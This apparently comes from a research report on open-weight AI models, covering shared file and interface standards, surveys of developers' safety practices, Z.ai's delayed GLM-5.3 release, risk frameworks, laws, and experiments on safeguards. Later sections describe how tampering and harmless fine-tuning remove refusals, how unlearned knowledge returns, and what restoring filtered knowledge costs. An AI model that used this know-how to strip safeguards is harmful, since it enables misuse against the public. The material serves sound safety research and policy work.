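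Programs send requests to a model through a programming interface, or API, which sets the format of requests and answers. OpenAI designed its interface for its own closed models. Makers of software for running open-weight models copied it so that customers could switch to an open model by changing little more than the address their requests go to. By October 2025, *Multi-Provider Inference API* (2025), an individual proposal posted with the IETF, the internet's main standards body, was calling OpenAI's newer Responses interface a "de facto standard".

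OpenAI's API format is not an industry-wide standard. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* points out that Google, Anthropic and Meta each have their own interface. OpenAI would benefit if its format became the standard, and is trying to bring that about with Open Responses, a public specification based on it. InfoQ's *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows* reported the specification in February 2026. The Open Responses website lists Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business and several makers of open-model software among its backers, but not Google or Anthropic, and gives no usage figures.

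Prompt templates have converged less. Chat models use special markers to show where the user's words end and the model's answer begins, and a model given the wrong markers often performs badly. Developers still choose different markers, but they share a way of shipping the template with the model. Hugging Face added this feature to its library in 2023 so that software can format a conversation correctly without the user knowing the details.

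The fastest of these standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects models to tools. Anthropic published it on November 25, 2024. Without a shared standard, ten AI applications and fifty tools could need 500 separate connectors, but with one they need only 60, because each application and each tool needs a single connector. Under MCP, an application connects to a tool's server, and the two exchange messages to establish what each supports. The server lists what it offers, such as searching a calendar. The model can then request a search, and the application passes the request to the server and returns the result. MCP fixes the form of these messages but not other matters, such as how an application declares which servers it uses, according to *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026).

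ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP) within about a year of its release. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to a new fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2025), reported 97 million monthly downloads of its developer kits and 10,000 active servers. MCP has also spread to Chinese AI, where a marketplace run by Baidu listed 45,340 servers, according to *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026).

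Such totals overstate how widely a standard is used, because automated systems download the same kit every time they rebuild a program, and marketplaces can list servers that nobody runs. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, found 131,727 recently active MCP projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They then dropped any with fewer than three stars, three contributors and 50 commits (saved changes), which left 33,319, about a quarter. That is still a lot for a protocol less than two years old. Only 1.4% of the projects they could classify dealt mainly with the security or privacy of MCP itself. This low share isn't damning, since most people who use a protocol have no reason to work on its security, but it does show that most of the effort goes elsewhere.

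### Licences without safety terms

Open-weight developers mostly borrowed their licences from software. Among the two million Hugging Face models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), permissive licences, chiefly Apache 2.0 and MIT, make up over 60% of the licences developers report. Both are decades old, so developers did not have to write new ones. They let people use a model for almost anything if they keep the copyright notice and licence text.

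A sizeable minority of models use licences written for AI. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) finds that these licences, including BigScience RAIL and OpenRAIL-M, have a substantial share on Hugging Face but not on GitHub. Of the common licences, these two come closest to a safety practice, because they forbid a list of harmful uses and require anyone who passes the model on to keep the restrictions.

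Licence restrictions often disappear when developers build models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from 1.6 million models into the applications that use them. In 35.5% of these steps, the application's developer replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. The figure covers all restrictions, including bans on commercial use, so we can't tell how often developers dropped a ban on harmful use. The licence labels are also self-reported. Still, safety conditions are unlikely to survive long in derivative models if a developer can drop them by typing a different licence name.

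### Recording where a model came from

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. Software companies already have a standard for this, SPDX, which helps them check whether a program contains a faulty component. In 2021 a group of volunteers began extending it to AI models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how the work went.

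The group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36, of which only five are compulsory for a model and six for a dataset. Early drafts called for recording everything, but practitioners objected that most organisations don't keep such detailed records. The group also knew that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face lack a complete model card, the older and longer form for describing a model. It therefore replaced a plan to list every possible kind of bias with one field for biases the developer already knows about. Rajbahadur and colleagues summarise the lesson as "Prioritize Adoption Over Comprehensiveness".

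The barcode was also minimal, but it was sufficient for its purpose. A short bill of materials may omit what a safety researcher most wants to know. Developers declare the training data for only 7.1% of Hugging Face models, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026). A standard field for this information doesn't help if developers can't or won't fill it in.

The SPDX extension came out in April 2024, about three years after the group formed. Rajbahadur and colleagues report a trial at one multinational company, where software could fill in 40% of the fields for models from outside suppliers. They give no figures for wider adoption, and there is a competing standard, CycloneDX. More than 90 volunteers took part in the meetings, but nobody had first collected written promises from across the industry, as McKinsey did for the barcode.

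Model signing deals with a narrower problem, which is whether a file is the one its developer published. The signing software computes a short fingerprint of each file and signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key. A user can recompute the fingerprints and check them against the signature. The Open Source Security Foundation, another part of the Linux Foundation, released the first stable version of its signing tool in April 2025, but figures for its use are hard to find. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer signed it, but not that the model was safe to begin with. Anyone who fine-tunes the model has to sign the new version.

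Matt White and colleagues proposed the Model Openness Framework in 2024 to grade how open AI models are. Nobel and colleagues quote its definition, "a ranked classification system" based on completeness and openness. A model with little more than open weights and basic documentation gets the lowest class, and one with all its data and code gets the highest. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), recommended the framework as the reference standard for judging which AI systems count as digital public goods, a status that no AI system had yet received. This recommendation does not mean the framework is widely used. The framework also measures openness and not safety, so a dangerous model could get the highest class.

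### Faster than the barcode, and often from closed companies

| Convention | Who proposed it | Who maintains it now | Opened deliberately? | Time to become usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Hugging Face, 2022 | PyTorch Foundation, since April 2026 | Yes | Under four years, for new models |
| GGUF | llama.cpp, 2023 | llama.cpp | Yes | No comparable figure |
| OpenAI-style interface | OpenAI | OpenAI and the Open Responses project | Others copied it first | Common for open models; not universal |
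| Shipping a prompt template with the model | Hugging Face, 2023 | Hugging Face | Yes | No comparable figure |
| Apache 2.0 and MIT licences | Software developers, before modern AI | Text is fixed | Yes | Already usual in software |
| MCP | Anthropic, 2024 | Linux Foundation fund, since December 2025 | Yes | About a year |
| SPDX for AI | Volunteer group, 2021 to 2024 | Linux Foundation | Yes | Not yet |

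The grocers took 31 months to choose a symbol, and most supermarkets still had no scanner ten years later. Safetensors and MCP took almost no time to agree on, since in each case one company published a specification and others took it up. Adoption was also faster, because adopting a file format takes a developer an afternoon, or no time if the library does it, while a supermarket had to buy scanners. SPDX for AI, the only convention here that went through a long committee process, took about as long to agree on as the barcode did.

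Companies can therefore create a technical standard by publishing first and agreeing later, which the barcode's history gave little reason to expect. But the successful companies published specifications, and Anthropic and OpenAI did so while keeping their main models closed. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* attributes MCP's quick growth to its being open from the start, and Code Engineered's *When Open Standards and Specs are Better Than Open Source* compares such protocols to email, which works between open and closed programs. MCP would probably have spread among ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini even if nobody had released a model's weights.

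Safetensors is better evidence that open weights lead to shared safety standards. A company that never releases its weights has little need for a safe format to distribute them, and Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says that the risk of the older pickle format became unacceptable once sharing models was central to the field. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) calls Safetensors a "de facto standard for open-weight model distribution". Both organisations have an interest in making these claims, but the low share of new models that use pickle supports them.

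The conventions that spread quickly among open-weight models all provide what *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) calls technical interoperability. They make models easier to connect, load or reuse. They do this for any model, so someone who removes the refusals from an open model can still save it as safetensors, publish it under the Apache licence and connect it to tools through MCP.

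## Surveys of safety practice among open-weight developers

Safety practices have converged much less than file formats. By October 2025, most developers of popular open-weight models mentioned keeping unsafe material out of training, but almost none reported any other safeguard suited to a model that anyone can alter.

### Ten popular models, five safeguards

Stephen Casper and colleagues surveyed open-weight developers in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They considered organisations that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, took the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face, and chose the most downloaded model from each. They then searched the models' technical reports and model cards for five safeguards.

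| Safeguard | What the developer does | Developers who mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Safe data curation | Keeps dangerous or abusive material out of training | 6 |
| Tamper-resistant training | Trains the model so that later fine-tuning can't easily bring back dangerous abilities | 0 |
| Tampering tests | Alters the model as an attacker might, then measures what it can do | 1 |
| Staged release | Gives a small group access before publishing the weights | 0 |
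| Provenance | Adds ways to trace copies and derivatives | 0 |

Of the 50 possible entries, 43 are blank. DeepSeek R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 have none at all.

The figure for data curation is also weaker evidence than it looks. Alibaba and Google each wrote one to three sentences on the subject for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, while IBM wrote a full section for its Granite model. Casper and colleagues point out that some of these passages concern safety training late in development, which is easier to undo than filtering the data a model first learns from. Model cards often omit how much data the developer removed. Casper and colleagues describe blocking known bad sources as "a common but not standardized practice".

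Developers may do more than they publish, and Casper and colleagues stress that a blank entry doesn't prove that a developer skipped the step. An unpublished procedure may make one model safer, but other developers can't copy it, so it can't spread in the way the barcode hypothesis requires.

The choice of models is a more serious limitation. Downloads measure popularity, and several of the ten were small models that probably didn't warrant elaborate tests. Perhaps four were near the frontier when they came out: Qwen3, DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss and GLM-4.5. Two of those four developers mention data curation and one mentions tampering tests, so the results are no better for the models that matter most. The sample also leaves out Moonshot's Kimi and Meta's Llama.

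Casper and colleagues also looked at six image and video generators that people often use to make deepfakes. Only two, FLUX and Wan, came with any mention of safe data curation, and neither mention was longer than three sentences. The harm was already well known, and the *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, calls the science of preventing image-based abuse comparatively mature. It attributes the difficulty to standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people can remove. This fits the theory that developers are slow to pay for protecting strangers.

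OpenAI supplied the only report of tampering tests. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it, and published the results in a separate paper. Just before the release, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) wrote in *Beyond the Binary* that OpenAI had delayed the model over safety concerns and promised to test it against the framework it used for its closed models. They thought this might set a precedent. Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar test on its model Inkling in 2026, but that July the Singapore Consensus still described such testing as "currently uncommon in practice".

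### GLM-5.3 and the two-week wait

The most notable change since the survey came from Z.ai, one of the companies with a blank row. On August 14, 2026, it announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the safety organisation Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

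Z.ai had trained for some of this ability but got more than it wanted. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training, which follows a model's initial training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On another test, with 869 tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 within two hours, while GLM-5.2 solved 29. Filtering only the initial training data does little to prevent gains like these.

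Z.ai presents these scores on the card as achievements, alongside results for coding and office work. The card includes no findings from the two weeks of safety evaluation and no score for a version fine-tuned to attack. It also doesn't give the result that would have led Z.ai to withhold the weights, so readers can't tell how much risk the company was willing to accept.

The wait also had an announced end, so it was more a head start for defenders than an open decision about whether to publish. A head start is still useful, because a program's maintainers can fix a flaw before everyone has the tool that finds it. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic chose a longer-lasting restriction and require organisations to register before using their models most capable of cyberattacks. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious requests but acknowledged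 that it couldn't control how people modified the model once the weights were public. The model card later showed 410,074 downloads in a month, three fine-tuned derivatives and 37 versions stored at lower precision.

Z.ai also treated its own models differently. It published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, while those of the full model were still on hold. It is unclear whether the smaller model went through the same evaluation. If it didn't, that may be because it was less capable.

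In July 2026 the US and British governments' AI institutes also jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, which is the most severe outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. This result is reassuring about Kimi K3 but less so about GLM-5.3, which scored far higher than Kimi K3 when Z.ai ran the same benchmark.

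The developers of three open models released in 2026, GLM-5.3, Inkling and Meta's Muse Spark Open, described some safety evaluation before release. That is more than the 2025 survey suggested. But the three may not be representative of the 2026 models from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and Amazon. Their safety practices are probably better than average, because a company that takes an unusual safety step has good reason to announce it.

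### A framework written for open weights

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It adapts a general framework that Concordia AI had written with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The older document often assumed that a developer could restrict access to a model, watch how people used it and withdraw it. Tse and colleagues went through each stage to find the steps that depend on such control, and proposed replacements for them. There are six stages:

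1. Risk identification: list the ways in which open release could lead to misuse or accidents.
2. Risk thresholds: decide in advance how much risk is unacceptable.
3. Risk analysis: test the model, including after deliberate tampering, and compare it with what people can already get.
4. Risk evaluation: place the release in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Risk mitigation: reduce the risk, for instance by filtering training data or releasing the model in steps.
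6. Risk governance: decide who is responsible, both inside the company and among those who adapt or host the model.

A developer can openly release a green-zone model straight away. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or widens it gradually, and in the red zone, the developer suspends the release. Tse and colleagues also scale testing to the model's ability. An open model that surpasses the best closed ones should get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simple checks.

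The developer sets the thresholds by considering four dimensions. The deployment environment is where and under what rules people will use the model, which for open weights could be anywhere. The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm, from a criminal group to a careless operator. Enabling capability is the dangerous things the model can do, and the developer should measure it assuming that a well-resourced attacker has fine-tuned the model. Societal resilience is society's ability to withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed societal resilience.

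The framework has no numerical method for combining its four dimensions and relies on "a holistic judgment" instead, so reasonable people could put the release of GLM-5.3 in different zones. The model's deployment environment is as wide as it could be. With 753 billion parameters, it is too large for ordinary laptops, so most attackers would need rented machines or a smaller derivative. Its ability to build attacks had more than doubled on one benchmark, and nobody has published how much further fine-tuning could increase it. In the release's favor, software maintainers had two weeks to use the model's findings.

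Tse and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds specific to open-weight models "have not yet been articulated", and for now they borrow red lines from the general framework. They argue that an open model should face a lower threshold than a closed one but don't say how much lower. They also expect developers to reach different conclusions about the same model, depending on how much risk each will tolerate. The grocers' limit of one undetected barcode misreading in 20,000 left much less room for such disagreement.

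A threshold that depends on societal resilience is harder to apply to open weights than to a product sold country by country, because anyone in the world can download the weights on the day they are released. A developer would have to choose whether to use the resilience of its home country, the global average or the weakest place the model will reach, and these could lead to very different thresholds.

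The framework's list of risks leaves out loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. They have a point, because a model with dangerous tendencies has them whether or not its weights are public. But a company can shut down a misbehaving model it hosts, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded one, and much of the rest of the framework depends on that difference. The exclusion is also incomplete, because the borrowed red lines include one for loss of control. Under stage four, a model that crossed that line should not be released, even though stage one doesn't list the risk.

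Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of staged access, but Z.ai released the model three months before the framework came out, so the release shaped the framework. The GLM-5.3 model card would also fall short of the framework's standards. Tse and colleagues call tests of a maliciously fine-tuned version "a necessary step for open-weight release", and they want developers to test again whenever post-training methods change, which is how GLM-5.3 got its new abilities. Z.ai's next comparable model will be a better test of whether the company applies the framework. If Z.ai publishes that model's zone, the reasons for it and the results of the fine-tuned tests, other developers will have an example to copy.

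### The same words for different things

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 resemble the framework and agree on a few points. The framework by Tse and colleagues, the paper by Casper and colleagues, and the Singapore Consensus all recommend that developers test a model after malicious fine-tuning, and all three treat filtered training data as the hardest safeguard to remove. The first two also support staged access before full release, but the Consensus doesn't list it among its priorities for open-weight models.

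The three documents share several authors, however. Casper was one of the lead writers of the Singapore Consensus and gave feedback on the framework. Brian Tse sat on the steering committee for the Consensus, and his co-author Oskar Galeev was another of its lead writers. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be. The Consensus does have wider support, with contributors from Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, though it lists nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. It also describes itself as "not a policy document", so a contributor from Alibaba who agrees that tampering tests deserve more research has not committed the company to running them.

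In other cases people use the same words for different proposals.

| Term | One use | Another use |
|---|---|---|
| Staged or tiered release | Z.ai gave partners access first and everyone the weights about two weeks later | Özcan and colleagues would open a model only as far as the evidence of safety allows, which may mean never |
| Threat | Tse and colleagues include human error and the model's own flaws | Threat-actor profiling covers only people who intend harm |
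| Proportional evaluation | The least burdensome test that is equally effective | Tests that match the extra risks of open weights |

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues could find no commonly adopted standard for deciding whether to publish a model's weights, so they proposed tiered release. A developer would publish most models as usual. For a very capable model with clear scientific value, it would let only vetted researchers download the weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with patient data. Others could use the model in a sealed online environment without receiving the weights. Z.ai's release had a similar first step but ended with full publication, whereas Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may never become safe enough for that. They also admit that the system would cost money to run, and companies that give their models away may not want to pay for it.

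Developers often test for misuse without specifying what kind of attacker they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing an attacker by technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. It compares the safety policies that twelve AI developers had published by April 2026. The company Magic imagined a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others used phrases such as "low-skilled actor" without defining them, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker for either weapons or cyberattacks.

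The number of attempts an attacker can make can change a test result a great deal. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of producing a working attack on each attempt. An attacker who makes five attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵), and one who makes 100 has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Two developers with equally dangerous models could honestly report these two different figures. Tse and colleagues sort attackers into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with the resources of an AI developer, but they don't give each group a budget or a number of attempts. Zhang's scheme, which began as a master's project at Tsinghua University, would fill that gap if developers adopted it, but there is no sign so far that any have.

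"Proportional" is used in two ways. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) uses the word in its legal sense, in which a regulator shouldn't demand a costly test if a cheaper one is equally effective. It concedes that researchers still need to work out how to tell when two tests are equally effective. Patricia Paskov and colleagues (2026) call for proportional evaluation of open-weight models in particular. Tse and colleagues cite their paper and conclude from it that developers shouldn't simply import tests designed for closed models. The two ideas are compatible, but a company could appeal to proportionality to justify skipping a tampering test, and a critic could appeal to it to demand one.

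### What the law asks

Developers who release weights face the most requirements in the European Union. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models even when they are free. It exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models, open or closed, must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

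A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code emphasises safeguards before release and warnings to the people who will build on the model. The French developer Mistral had reportedly committed to the code by mid-2025.

The Act can also apply to someone who modifies a model. Tse and colleagues explain that the modifier becomes the legal provider if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission's guidelines ask whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing a model's refusals is the most common way to make it more dangerous, but it takes a tiny fraction of that computing power, so under this test the person who does it would usually escape the provider's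 duties.

American law mostly requires disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It covers open-weight models because it defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the trade publication The Paypers, it will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and give them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster says no other state had required.

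None of these state laws sets a level of danger above which a developer must keep the weights private. Zhang finds that governments have mostly enforced transparency about weapons and cyber risks without prescribing technical measures. A developer could comply by publishing a lenient framework and following it. The audits in Illinois may help with the second of the four tests of convergence. An auditor who checks several companies will want comparable evidence from all of them, but can compare only what the developers measure.

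Incident reporting also works less well for open weights. A company that hosts its own model can notice when a customer uses it to attack a hospital, but a company that has published the weights may learn about the attack from the news, or never find out that its model was involved. A reporting deadline has little effect if the developer doesn't know about the incident.

In China, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, recommends that developers and open-source communities draw up shared rules, warn users about risks and state which uses they prohibit. A list of prohibited uses does little to restrain somebody running a model at home. China's binding rules for generative AI services, which date from 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that these rules dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and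 less with tests for dangerous abilities.

### Looking for another Walmart

Kmart and Walmart could refuse to stock a product without a barcode, but most people who download model weights pay nothing, so they have no payment to withhold. Developers earn money in other ways. Z.ai, for example, sells subscriptions to its hosted models for $18 to $168 a month. A bank or government department buying such a service could insist on seeing the results of a tampering test, but there is little sign that any large customer has done so. Customers would also probably ask about risks to themselves, such as leaked data, before asking whether a stranger could use the same weights to attack others.

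Hugging Face is more like a supermarket, because it stands between developers and most of their users. By making safetensors the default, it changed what thousands of developers uploaded. Tse and colleagues see hosting platforms as one of the main places where anyone can still check who is using a model. In principle, Hugging Face could ask for a completed safety evaluation before hosting a frontier model. But it would then have to judge the evaluation, and Casper and colleagues note that such platforms already struggle to find and remove models that break their existing rules. A developer that Hugging Face turned away could also publish on ModelScope, a Chinese platform, or on its own website, whereas a food manufacturer dropped by Walmart had no such easy alternative.

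The European Commission probably comes closest to the role retailers played for barcodes, since the AI Act lets it fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine of that size gives developers a financial reason to adopt safeguards that would otherwise lose them money. It has less effect on a company with no European business, even though Europeans can still download its weights. Axios reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-source models.

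### Has practice converged?

The first test of convergence is whether most releases at or near the frontier follow a practice. On the 2025 figures, only data curation comes close, and it reaches a majority only if a mention of a sentence or two counts. Tamper-resistant training, staged release and provenance clearly fail the test. Testing for dangerous capabilities before release may have become usual during 2026, since Z.ai, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab all reported some form of it, but confirming this would require a count of the year's other leading models.

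The second test, whether developers follow the practice in comparable ways, has a clearer result, because no practice passes it. Developers who filter data rarely publish how much they removed. Researchers have not settled on a unit for tampering tests. They might report how many steps of fine-tuning a safeguard survives, how much text an attacker needs or what the computing costs, and a model that does well on one measure may do badly on another. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that happen to score well.

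The safety practices that have spread owe more to closed laboratories and governments than to open release. Safety policies are the best example. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would publish plans for managing severe risks, and the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. None of the twelve developers in Zhang's comparison is Chinese, although Chinese companies release many of the best open models and should be well represented if open release itself led developers to write such plans. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, but was not among the twelve.

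The comparison is imperfect because Chinese developers answer to different regulators, and some may give their government documents that the public never sees. Still, gpt-oss supports the same conclusion. The only tampering tests in the 2025 survey came from its developer, which sells mostly closed models and already had a framework for testing them.

It is harder to determine why Z.ai waited two weeks, because several possible motives would have led to much the same announcement. Z.ai may have been following the example of a closed laboratory, Anthropic, which had restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations that spring because of its hacking ability. It may also have wanted to get ahead of new regulation or to advertise its model as too powerful for immediate release, or it may have been worried about the harm the model could do.

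Openness more plausibly explains the spread of safety tools. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have each published a separate guard model that screens requests and answers for harmful content, and other developers can use these models for free. At least three of the ten organisations in the survey had therefore released a ready-made tool, while one had reported tampering tests. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they fit the prediction that cheap tools spread more widely than costly testing. However, other developers may not use the published guard models.

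Open weights have also made much of the underlying research possible. Casper and colleagues, for example, credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. But they also report that some major open-weight developers give no consistent legal protection to researchers who test safeguards in good faith, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

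A shared filter for training data may be the most promising candidate for a barcode-like standard. The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers share filters that remove child abuse material and instructions for biological weapons. Such filters are easy to pass on and remove nothing a developer wants to keep, so competitors would lose little by using the same one. A common filter would also make their claims about filtering comparable, because each could report which version it ran and how much text it removed.

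## Experiments on safeguards and dangerous capabilities in open-weight models

A shared filter for training data is worth adopting only if its effect survives the changes people make to a model after release. Since 2025 researchers have tested this several times, mostly on small models and with harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The effect of filtering lasted much longer than that of safeguards added to a finished model. Someone with the right data could still undo it cheaply, for under $100 of computing time in two cases that researchers have priced.

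Developers can build three kinds of safeguard into a model's weights. They can train a finished model to refuse harmful requests. They can try to remove information about a dangerous subject from it, which researchers call unlearning. Or they can keep the subject out of the training data. Many companies also screen requests and answers with a separate program, but someone who runs an open model themselves can leave that program out.

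### Refusals after tampering

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) measured how well 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters kept refusing harmful requests after nine kinds of tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that did the most damage. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing it was.

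They also excluded any result where the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by more than 10%. Without this rule, the figures would overstate the danger, because heavy tampering can produce a model that complies with every request but has little knowledge left. One model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers looked only for the most harmful answers.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 in their worst case. In a smaller trial with two larger models, greater size gave no protection. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter relatives under the same kind of tampering.

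Five of the 21 models were versions of one Llama model with extra defences, and these did little better. The ordinary model averaged 0.85 under malicious tampering, and so did the version with a defence called CRL. Another defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12 but made the model much less useful. Before tampering, the TAR version scored about 0.18 on general knowledge, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model.

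Some defences worked against a much weaker attack. With careful tuning, one defence cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, though only to 0.41 on another. The same defence failed against the full attack. It might stop someone who gives up quickly, but the attackers who matter most are unlikely to give up quickly.

Defences also tend to look better in the papers that introduce them. Hossain and colleagues repeat a finding from *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training (a step is one adjustment of the weights). Outside teams found that the best defences withstand several hundred. This is a good reason for everyone to use the same test. Joel Lean's monthly reports gave Cornish engineers a common test, and TamperBench, whose code is public,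 could give developers one if they published their scores on it.

### Safeguards lost by accident

Most people who fine-tune a model don't intend to weaken its safeguards, but they often do so by accident. The experiments in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) began with models that complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard set. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 100 harmless examples. Even when the researchers picked the examples that conflicted least with the models' safety training, the fine-tuned models complied with more than 52% of the requests. Examples picked at random weakened the safeguards more.

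That result comes from fine-tuning all of a model's weights. Many people use cheaper methods that adjust only a small part of them, which may reduce the loss. Hossain and colleagues tried both kinds on harmless data and found that both made models more harmful. Their ordinary Llama model averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, well below the 0.85 it reached under malicious tampering. Even 0.35 probably overstates the harm that users usually cause by accident, because the team reported the most harmful of the settings they tried, which an ordinary user wouldn't be looking for.

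People who fine-tune a model may not notice that it has become less safe. *SPQR* (2025) describes a "silent" loss of safety in image generators after harmless fine-tuning. Image quality stayed the same or improved, and the images still matched users' requests, but harmful output returned. A company that checks only whether its adapted model does its job would think the fine-tuning had worked. If the company then publishes its version for others to build on, the fault spreads.

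### Knowledge that comes back

Unlearning is meant to change how a model processes dangerous text internally, not just teach it to refuse requests. One method, RMU, retrains a model so that text about a chosen subject triggers random internal activity, while its response to other text stays the same. Another, circuit breaking, pushes the model's internal response to dangerous text away from the original.

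Both methods work reasonably well until someone trains the model further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that circuit breaking was about as good as data filtering at suppressing dangerous biology knowledge in an unaltered model, but it quickly stopped working when they trained the model on harmless text unrelated to biology. They argue that methods applied after the main training rarely change how a model stores what it knows, so a little more training is enough to bring the knowledge back.

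### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

Their filter has two stages. A simple program first searches each document for terms from a specialist list. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need another look. A small AI model then reads the rest and estimates how likely each document is to contain unsafe material, and the filter drops those that score above a set threshold. The run took a day and a half on 80 high-end processors. The second stage, which did most of the computing, used 0.83% as much computing power as training the main model.

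The researchers also tried a stricter filter that skipped the second stage and dropped every document the word search flagged. It removed 8.4% of the documents from the main part of training and 9.4% from the final part, many of them harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Anyone who always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, so they made two versions with answers that are harder to guess. On one of them, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no loss of general knowledge.

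They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning, which had undone circuit breaking, left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

Ten thousand steps is still not very many. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) assume that no one would need more than that to restore the missing knowledge, and they estimate the cost from the computing hours O'Brien and colleagues reported. One run takes about ten hours on a high-end processor, or $50 at $5 an hour.

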